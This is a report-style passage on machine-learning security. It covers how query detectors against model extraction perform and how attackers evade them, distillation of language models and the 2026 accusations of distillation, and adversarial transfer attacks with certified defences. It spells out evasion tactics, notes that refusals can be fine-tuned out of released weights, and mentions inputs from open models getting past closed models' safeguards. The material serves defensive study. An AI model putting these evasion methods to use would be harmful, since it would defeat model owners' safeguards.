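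That figure is probably too optimistic for Fernhill. The simulated attacker took skin photographs from a public collection called BCN20000, and the small classifier was trained on other photographs from the same collection as examples of attacks. The attacker and detector also shared a collection in two of the other three tasks. In the fourth, face recognition, they used different collections, and the detector caught 83.9% of Knockoff Nets batches, which suggests that it can work without a shared collection.

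### Thresholds set on the wrong traffic

All these detectors need a cut-off between normal and suspicious traffic. Owners can't set it using attacks they haven't seen, so they use queries they believe to be harmless. Researchers use public test images for this, so the cut-off gives the intended rate of false alarms only if real customers' queries look like those images.

Suppose Fernhill sets its threshold so that 1% of the photographs in a public collection of moles cause an alarm. It expects 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 customer queries. But the clinics' cameras and lighting differ from those in the collection, and 5% of their photographs exceed the threshold, so Fernhill gets 5,000 false alarms instead. If the scores follow a normal curve, a modest shift of 0.69 standard deviations is enough to cause this increase, because 1% of scores lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the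 mean and 5% lie more than 1.64 above it.

The extra false alarms make the true ones harder to find. If an attacker sends 5,000 queries and the detector flags 90% of them, Fernhill gets 4,500 true alarms. With 1,000 false alarms, 82% of all alarms are true, but with 5,000 false alarms, fewer than half are true, and Fernhill would block doctors' photographs more often than the attacker's.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues measured such a shift by simulating harmless users who queried the CIFAR-10 model with images from STL10, a dataset that shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes but takes its pictures from ImageNet. The rate of false alarms rose from 0.02% to 5.27% of users. Raising the threshold from 0.154 to 0.25 brought the rate back to almost zero and barely affected detection. An owner can only make that correction after seeing what real customers send, and must be sure that no attacker is among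 them.

Yao and colleagues set their threshold three standard deviations above the average score on harmless validation data. If scores were normally distributed, this would give false alarms for about 0.13% of batches. On CIFAR-10, the rate was between 1.7% and 4.1% with batches of 50 and zero with batches of 500. Results for PRADA, an older detector that measures the distances between a user's queries, show that a threshold may give a very different false alarm rate in another test. Two teams ran PRADA on CIFAR-10 with 500 queries per user and almost the same threshold (0.973 and 0.97). Sadeghzadeh and colleagues recorded false alarms for 0.05% of users, while Yao and colleagues recorded them for 36%.

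### Queries that resemble a customer's

An attacker who knows what Fernhill sells can send photographs of moles. Public collections of skin photographs exist, and Atli and colleagues point out that search engines and data vendors can supply unlabelled images for almost any field. If the attacker's images come from the same distribution as the customers', a detector that uses only the images can't tell them apart better than chance. Atli and colleagues argue this from how detection works and did not run the experiment. They conclude that such an attacker can copy a complex model undetected, as long as queries stay cheap and plentiful.

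Realistic queries also tend to make better training data, since they resemble the inputs the surrogate will later receive. Oliynyk and colleagues found that attacks using images from the right field but a different source are the least studied, although they may be the most practical against image classifiers. The published detection rates come mostly from tests of attackers who made less effort than a serious rival would.

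An attacker with only a few realistic images can mix them into its queries as cover. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues gave their attacker 1,000 normal images for this purpose. If 90% of the queries are cover, the attack needs ten times as many queries in total. HODA still detected most of these mixtures after monitoring more queries from each user. The exception was Knockoff Nets against the CIFAR-10 model with 90% cover, which HODA did not detect reliably even after 4,000 queries.

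Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. HODA needs 100 queries from a user, so an attack with 50,000 queries would take 500 accounts, which Sadeghzadeh and colleagues regard as a serious expense. Raj and colleagues' attacker sent only 5,000 queries and would need 50 accounts. Yao and colleagues try to link such accounts by comparing the average distances of two clients' queries from the typical training images, and they treat the clients as partners if a test finds no significant difference. The test could also link two honest clinics that photograph similar patients. Each client in Yao and colleagues' experiment also sent 50,000 queries, ten times as many as Raj and colleagues' entire attack.

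An attacker whose account is blocked after 100 queries can still train a copy on the 100 answers. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues trained copies of the CIFAR-10 model on 100 answers and got an average accuracy of 17.1%, where guessing gives 10%. But they trained those copies in the same way as the private model, from random weights. An attacker who starts from a strong public model could probably train a much more accurate copy with the same number of answers.

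## Training language models on a competitor's answers

Fernhill's server returns only one of six diagnoses, but a chatbot returns whole paragraphs, and a competitor can train its own language model to write similar ones. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Security researchers classify distilling someone else's model without permission as model stealing, though lawyers disagree about whether it is theft.

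### What a public base saves

The developer collects prompts, records the teacher's answers and fine-tunes a public model to reproduce them. A language model writes one token at a time, so for a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the student minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}; \theta)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, gives to the teacher's next token. This is the loss from the previous section for a server that returns only a label, except that every token now serves as a label. LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released to researchers in 2023, picks each token from a list of 32,000, so a token can carry up to 15 bits of information. One of Fernhill's diagnoses carries at most 2.6.

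A pretrained student can already predict most of the tokens in the teacher's answers. If it gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9, that token carries only about 0.15 bits of new information for it. Like the copies of BERT-based services, the student learned the language in pretraining, so it mainly has to learn from the answers how to follow instructions, lay out a response and work through a problem before answering.

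In the original 2015 version of distillation, the student model learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models don't reveal enough information for competitors to do this. Competitors have to learn from the text alone.

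### From copied style to copied reasoning

In March 2023, Stanford researchers created Alpaca by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. They reported a total cost of under $600. Alpaca seemed close in quality to the OpenAI model, and other groups soon made similar claims for their own models trained on another model's answers. One group estimated that its model, Vicuna, reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

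Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which other people had posted on the web. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

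Tests with known answers gave much worse results. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31, the students scored as follows:

| Base model | Before imitation | After general conversations | After ChatGPT's answers to factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on general conversations made the student models less accurate, and adding more conversations didn't help, but using a larger base model did. The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, while the student with the most training data did so 81% of the time. The students' confident, well-organised answers probably hid mistakes from crowdworkers who didn't know the subject.

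Copying a single skill worked much better. For the last column, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 factual questions with answers, and training on these closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT. They concluded that a company whose base model is much stronger than its competitors' faces little risk from imitation. A company that fine-tunes an off-the-shelf model on private data, as Fernhill does, faces more risk. They acknowledged that better data collection might change the result.

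In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model whose answers made better training data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and the training favours those with the right final answer. An early version's score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to write long solutions in which it checked its own work. The training took 10,400 steps with 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions.

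DeepSeek then fine-tuned six public Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. It did not use reinforcement learning on these models. DeepSeek reported that they surpassed the original instruction-tuned versions of the same models. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it also reported that they outperformed small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made these comparisons itself, but anyone can download the fine-tuned models and repeat the tests.

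The results from R1's student models narrow the 2023 critique but don't refute it. The students started from stronger base models than LLaMA, as Gudibande and colleagues had recommended, and trained on worked solutions instead of general conversation. A worked solution shows the student a procedure it can reuse on new problems, whereas a short factual answer mostly teaches that one fact. The R1 results concern reasoning, so they don't show that a student can cheaply acquire a teacher's broad knowledge.

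DeepSeek owned this teacher model, but the method works just as well with a model owned by someone else. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. The paper is one of more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which appeared on NDTV in November 2026.

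### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, the American company Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the companies allegedly got access through resellers.

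The figures come from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic linked the accounts to the three companies through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, unnamed partners had seen the same activity on their own platforms, which gives some outside support for the attribution. The published account contains no logs that would let outsiders check the counts.

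OpenAI had complained eleven days earlier in a letter to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In the passages quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and described networks of unauthorised resellers, but did not say how much data they had collected. On the same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini model's reasoning. Both companies based their accounts on what they saw on their own services.

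In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven Chinese companies and gave larger figures:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
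| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no new count |
| SenseTime | none | no count |

The September periods differ too much for a ranking. The exchange counts also measure use of Claude better than they measure how much of Claude ended up in another model, because an exchange is not necessarily a training example. Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of one batch of over 3 million exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

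The American government added its own accusations that month in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

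The advisory provides less confirmation than readers might expect from three agencies. Anthropic says that it shares its findings with the authorities, so the agencies may partly be repeating its evidence. They list the models and skills that DeepSeek copied, but don't explain how they traced the copying. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out, so it could only have contributed to later versions.

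### Detecting and limiting distillation

A single prompt from a distiller can look ordinary, so Anthropic searches for groups of accounts that send variations of the same prompt, concentrate on one skill, or share payment methods and timing. The February figures average about 690 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could reach. Distillers can also get many accounts through resellers. Anthropic describes one reseller's network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

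Companies can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but this would also mislead honest customers flagged by mistake. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues judged that existing defences often reduced quality too much for practical use.

On 12 October, Anthropic reported that new measures had cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90% to 99%, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The figure covers only the tokens of Claude's reasoning that distillers extract, which Anthropic says fell by a factor of 10 to 100. It excludes Claude's final answers, which are less valuable but still usable as training data. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises,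 so the measured amount would fall whether its detectors blocked a distiller or the distiller evaded them.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes Anthropic's measures, which restrict how reasoning can move between accounts, screen requests with a two-stage classifier, and punish repeated attempts with bans and usage caps. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would block 100,000 of every 100 million legitimate requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, so honest customers may pay for answers they never receive. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that only internal evaluations support the new protections so far, and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the protections will work.

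A company can also avoid the detectors by buying records of other people's conversations with a competitor's model. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from third-party applications and routing services. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), this route is hard to block because the original users may have been legitimate customers.

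### The response from China and the question of theft

Most of the published denials have come from the Chinese government. On 9 September, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the American allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The Foreign Ministry dismissed the US advisory as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Zhipu did not immediately answer Reuters's questions about Anthropic's October report.

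The Commerce Ministry also argued that distillation is normal practice everywhere, including in the United States. Testifying in his 2026 case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Elon Musk acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). His testimony supports the claim that the method is common, but it doesn't address the allegations about stolen credentials and fake accounts.

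Critics also object that the accusers trained on other people's work without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York. Anthropic has argued that such training is fair use because it analyses the works and doesn't replace them. Distillers could make a similar argument about Claude's answers, though the argument would be weaker for a model that competes directly with Claude. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their own practices differed from those of the Chinese companies but received no reply before publication.

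Sokhansanj argues that distillation itself is hard to treat as theft under American law. It doesn't copy a model's code, and a company generally has no copyright in text that its model wrote. Trade-secret law protects information that the owner keeps secret, but any customer can get the model's ordinary answers. He thinks the better legal case is against the false identities and other tricks that distillers use to regain access after a ban.

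The one exception he allowed in July was that the trade-secret argument would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they could. Two months later, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had done so. If true, this strengthens Anthropic's legal position considerably more than the number of exchanges does.

### How much the answers contribute

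In February, Lambert independently estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is at least a thousand times as much as Gudibande and colleagues' largest training set, and far more than the 20 billion tokens in a comparable fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on. He thought this much data could noticeably improve a model.

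The estimate depends on the assumed length of each exchange. The three agencies' advisory describes billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which, taken literally, suggests closer to a thousand tokens per exchange. The quantity of data is also a crude measure of its value. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a teacher model's answers make a student model worse for reasons they couldn't predict.

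He doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' progress. The best models now need large amounts of reinforcement learning, which requires a model to generate its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them. DeepSeek's small student models worked without this step, but they learned from a model that had already been trained this way.

Lambert and Sokhansanj both noted that DeepSeek had apparently used Claude little. Lambert expected 150,000 exchanges to make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model, and Sokhansanj observed that DeepSeek was still among China's strongest developers. The September figure of 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks weakens that argument for DeepSeek's newer models, although some of those exchanges served customers. It doesn't affect the argument for R1, which was already a year and a half old.

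The people Reuters interviewed also disagreed about why Chinese models had narrowed the gap. An American official said Washington regarded distillation as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents Reuters reviewed show that Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, openly train on American models' answers. The documents don't confirm Anthropic's counts or its claims about fake accounts.

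A direct test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one with the harvested answers and one without, and compare them. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gave no scores. Sokhansanj proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation study the question before Congress adopts tougher rules.

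### When the student becomes a public base

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and its students, so other developers can start from models that are already distilled. They can also run R1 on their own computers and collect as many answers as they like, with the full reasoning and the probability of every token, and no company can ban their accounts or summarise the reasoning first. Anthropic's restrictions can slow the initial copying of Claude's abilities into a student, but they don't affect further copying once that student is openly released.

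If Anthropic is right that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, anyone who builds on an open version of those models benefits indirectly from Claude. The benefit can also reach other American companies. Tom's Hardware, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, among others, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

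Anthropic's main safety concern is that distilled models lose the teacher's safeguards. Gudibande and colleagues had found that their student models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they also learned when to decline. This seems to conflict with that concern, but a student learns refusals only if its developer leaves them in the training data. It can't learn the separate classifiers that screen requests to Claude, because these aren't part of the answers. Once the weights are public, other developers can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

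An outsider would struggle to establish whose answers went into a public student, since comparing weights reveals only the base model it started from.

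## Adversarial inputs made on public models, and defences assembled from them

An attacker can make Fernhill's model give a wrong answer without copying it first. An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change that makes a model misclassify it. In a photograph, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. An adversarial input made on one model transfers if another model also misclassifies it. A patient making a false insurance claim could alter a photograph of a harmless mole until ResNet-50 processes it quite differently, and hope that Fernhill's model then diagnoses melanoma.

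The attacker can do all of this work on their own computer and send the private model a single image. A detector such as HODA, which waits for 100 queries from a user, therefore gets almost no evidence of the attack.

### Changing the public model's features

Researchers have known since 2013 that adversarial inputs can transfer between models. In 2017, Papernot and colleagues used this to attack models that return only answers. They built a surrogate by querying the target, made adversarial inputs on the surrogate and sent them to the target. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018), Wang and colleagues instead used the public base model from which a private model had been built. They altered an image until the base model's internal features for it resembled those for an image of another class. If the private model had kept the layers that produced those features, it tended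 to give both images the same label.

A simpler version of the attack only pushes the features away from their original values. Let $F$ be the public model's feature layers, $x$ the original image and $\delta$ the change to it. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; 1-\cos\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(x)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon,\;\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to each colour value separately, so with the common choice of $\varepsilon = 8/255$, no value may change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

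The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker adds a little random noise to the image, then many times over moves each colour value a small step in the direction that increases the objective and cuts back any change that exceeds $\varepsilon$. The noise is necessary because the objective is at its minimum for the unaltered image, where the gradient is zero and gives no direction.

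Fernhill's last layer turns features into scores, so a large change in the features can change the diagnosis. Suppose there are only two features, and the attack moves them from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, −0.8), a vector at right angles to the original. If the score for "harmless" minus the score for "melanoma" is the sum of the features, it falls from 1.4 to −0.2 and the diagnosis flips. If it is the first feature minus the second, it rises from 0.2 to 1.4 and the diagnosis stays the same. The attacker doesn't know the private last layer and can't aim at a particular decision boundary, so they move the features far enough that they will probably cross one.

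The private model's features change exactly as the public model's do if the owner froze the public layers, but less predictably if the owner fine-tuned every layer, as Fernhill did.

### Which details help the attacker

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the base model and how the owner fine-tuned it. They used 21 public image models, mostly versions of ResNet-50 and AlexNet pretrained on unlabelled photographs. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, pets and flowers), adding one or three new final layers and training either only those layers or all the weights.

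That gives 16 variants of each base, and 5,040 ordered pairs of target and surrogate that share a base. The study's total of about 20,000 comparisons therefore seems to count each pair under roughly four attack settings. (It reports 352 models, although 21 × 16 is 336. The other 16 probably belong to a separate test, described below.)

They compared four kinds of attack on each target:

- a white-box attack, made on the target itself;
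- a surrogate attack, made on another model fine-tuned from the same base, which may differ from the target in dataset, training mode or number of new layers;
- a "backbone attack", which uses only the public base and the objective above;
- a black-box attack, which tries random changes and may query the target 10 times per image.

Surrogate attacks weakened most when the attacker was wrong about whether the owner had trained all the weights or only the last layers. Being wrong about the dataset mattered less, and being wrong about the number of new layers mattered least. Surrogate attacks were nearly as successful as white-box attacks when the owner had trained only the last layers. They were much weaker when the owner had retrained every weight, and knowing the other details then hardly helped.

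The backbone attack needs none of these details, yet it beat the black-box attack and almost all the surrogate attacks, however the owner had fine-tuned the model. This may be because a surrogate attack aims at the surrogate's decision boundaries, which can differ from the target's, while the backbone attack disturbs features that both models share. Arakelyan and colleagues describe its success as close to that of white-box attacks, but show the gap only in charts.

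In the separate test, they trained two sets of models from the same ResNet-50, changing only the batch size. Attacks made on one set worked about as well against the other as the backbone attack did, or slightly worse. They conclude that knowing the base weights helps an attacker as much as knowing everything else. But both sets started from the same public weights, so the attacker who was supposed to lack those weights had them too. The result shows that an attacker who already has the base weights gains little from also knowing the training settings.

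The black-box comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because it allowed only ten queries per image. The study gives the usual budget for such attacks as 1,000 to 100,000 queries, and an attacker with that budget might do much better without the public base.

A third problem is that the success rate includes every image the target misclassifies after the attack, even those it got wrong before. If a model is wrong on 20% of unaltered images and on 70% after the attack, the attack may have changed anywhere from 50 to 70 of every 80 correct answers, depending on how many of the earlier mistakes remain. This makes it hard to interpret the averages, which vary with the base model from 48% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and from 64% to 99% on CIFAR-100, but only from 25% to 50% on flowers and from 44% to 50% on pets. The highest CIFAR figures come from base models trained to colour black-and-white photographs,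 and these models may have made poor classifiers. The lower figures for specialised subjects are mildly encouraging for Fernhill.

### Good and bad surrogates

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors to classify images as real or manipulated, combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. Using each detector in turn, they altered 2,000 manipulated images, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, so that the detector classified them as real, then tested the altered images on the other 59. They counted only the images that the target detector had classified correctly before the attack.

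They used two attacks. AutoAttack combines several standard methods. The other, CW-EOT, looks for changes that still work after small random rotations, shifts and noise. The table shows how many percentage points a shared characteristic added to the success rate when the researchers held the other recorded characteristics fixed:

| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
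| Exact architecture | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training images | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad type of architecture | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Shared pretraining helped under both attacks, which supports the idea that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their public base. The results also show that the best surrogate depends on the attack.

The average success rate over randomly chosen surrogates was low, at 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT, but it shouldn't reassure a defender much. Mamede and colleagues also found that, for 96.37% of images, attacking at least one of the other 59 detectors produced a version that fooled the target. The figure was still 64.48% after excluding surrogates that shared the target's architecture or had been trained on all its manipulated training images.

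These higher figures apply to an attacker who knows which version of an image will work. A real attacker would have to try them, and even the restricted test allows 60 or 80 versions per image, depending on the target. A detector of suspicious queries could notice that many attempts. The restricted test also allows surrogates with the same kind of pretraining as the target, so it doesn't show what happens when the attacker's public model is unrelated to the owner's.

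A bigger or more general public model isn't necessarily a better surrogate. In *Introducing Foundation Models as Surrogate Models*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023) expected large general-purpose models to work well because they recognise so many things. They attacked pet and car classifiers whose architecture, weights and training data they didn't know, using a single gradient step and $\varepsilon = 16/255$. Adversarial images made on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet succeeded 7.71% of the time on average, compared with 4.37% for those made on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

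CLIP's features separate cats from dogs clearly but leave only narrow gaps between similar classes such as breeds, so Zhang and colleagues suspected that moving an image's features gave little guidance on how to change its label. They fine-tuned CLIP with a loss from face recognition that forces classes apart, and the attack's success rate rose to 13.47%. The fine-tuning used labelled copies of the images they meant to attack, and about 690 were enough for the 37 breeds. An attacker who can label a few hundred relevant images therefore gets a better surrogate, but 13% is far below what Arakelyan and colleagues report for attackers who have the target's own base model.

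The same risk exists outside photography. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) studies public models for electrical brain recordings, and argues that keeping the fine-tuned weights private doesn't necessarily stop attacks prepared on the public model. Since many systems can share one public model, its weaknesses may affect all of them. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) studies a harder attack, which succeeds only if the private model gives a label the attacker chose in advance. The insurance fraud needs this kind of attack, because any diagnosis other than melanoma would be useless. Inputs prepared on open language models have also sometimes got past the safeguards of closed ones.

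### A guarantee from random noise

Owners can download public models too, and one use for them is a defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\,\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $f$ is an ordinary classifier, $g$ is the smoothed one, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $p$ be the probability that $f$ gives a noisy copy the most common label. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that $g$ returns the same label for every image within a distance

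$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of $x$. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the curve below it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state the fuller version, $R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_a)-\Phi^{-1}(p_b)\big)$, where $p_a$ and $p_b$ belong to the two most common labels. The short formula assumes that the runner-up gets all the remaining probability, which is the worst case.

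With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $R$ is about 0.64. The worst case for the defender is a classifier with one flat boundary, because no other classifier with the same $p$ can lose correct votes faster as an attacker moves the image. With 90% of the noisy copies on the correct side, this boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the image. Moving the image 0.3 towards the boundary reduces the correct share to $\Phi(1.28-0.3/0.5)$, about 75%, and moving it 0.64 ties the vote.

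The proof does not depend on how $f$ works or how the attacker found the change, so the guarantee holds against inputs made on any surrogate, and even against an attacker who has all of the owner's weights.

In practice, the owner has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower bound, which limits the radius. With 10,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, the lower bound is only 0.9993 even if the vote is unanimous, so $R\approx 3.2\,\sigma$. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.

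### Building the defence from public parts

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so $p$ is usually too low for a useful guarantee. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) addressed this by placing a specially trained denoiser in front of an unchanged pretrained classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues avoided training a denoiser by using a public diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures.

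A diffusion model works with many noise levels, numbered by a timestep $t$. At each one it expects the image to have been scaled by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and mixed with noise of variance $1-\alpha_t$. The owner picks the timestep that matches the smoothing noise:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

They then scale the noisy image to match, run the diffusion model once to remove the noise, and pass the result to the classifier. A diffusion model normally runs hundreds of times to generate a picture. Carlini and colleagues found that running it that many times on the noisy image made the result sharper but less accurate, because the model invented details that changed what the picture showed.

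The public generator also outperformed purpose-built denoisers, apparently because it was trained on many noise levels. In a test on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, a classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of images cleaned by a diffusion model trained only on that noise level, and 72.3% when the model was trained on the full range.

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model with 552 million weights with BEiT, a public classifier with 305 million. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that the combination classified correctly with a guarantee at the stated radius. The share is zero wherever the radius exceeds $3.2\,\sigma$.

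| Guaranteed radius | $\sigma=0.25$ | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 82.8% | 77.1% | 60.0% |
| $R=0.5$ | 71.1% | 67.8% | 50.0% |
| $R=1.0$ | 0% | 54.3% | 42.0% |
| $R=1.5$ | 0% | 38.1% | 35.5% |
| $R=2.0$ | 0% | 0% | 29.5% |
| $R=3.0$ | 0% | 0% | 13.1% |

The 71.1% at radius 0.5 was 14 points above the best earlier result from any method. At radius 3, some specially trained models did better. BEiT alone correctly classifies 88.6% of ImageNet's validation images, so smoothing also reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat.

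The defence needs no training, but it is slow to run. Each guarantee on ImageNet took 10,000 noisy copies of the image. Carlini and colleagues report a running time of 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 graphics processor, with 32 images in a batch. At that rate, one guarantee would take over four hours, or about eight minutes if they meant 1.5 seconds for the whole batch. Either is too slow for a clinic waiting for a diagnosis. An owner can return a label after as few as ten copies, but that is too few to certify a useful radius for that photograph.

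Denoising leaves small errors that the classifier has never seen. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the classifier on images for which they had found noise that the diffusion model handled especially badly. With the same diffusion model and a smaller version of BEiT, they raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 62% to 74% at radius 0.5, and from 13% to 29% at radius 3. They tested only 100 images, so the 74% has a standard error of about 4 points and can't be distinguished from Carlini and colleagues' 71.1%. The improvement at radius 3 is more convincing, although ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images achieved more than half of it.

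### Training on generated images

Adversarial training is the older and more common defence. At every step, the owner makes adversarial versions of the training images and trains the model to classify them correctly:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Adversarially trained models tend to become robust on their training images while getting worse on new ones, so they benefit from far more data than ordinary classifiers need. Diffusion models can generate this extra data, and Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that the generated images help even when the diffusion model was trained only on the classifier's own training set.

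*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares several such methods on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack with $\varepsilon=8/255$ and full access to the model, accuracy was 55.27% without generated images, 63.35% with 1 million, 67.31% with 20 million and 71.31% with 50 million. The models and training times also differed, so the images don't account for the whole gain.

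They also trained the classifier to bring its internal features for an adversarial image closer to the features that the diffusion model computes for the original. This raised the best CIFAR-10 result to 72.03%, with 95.13% on unaltered images. The diffusion model isn't needed after training, so the finished classifier runs at normal speed.

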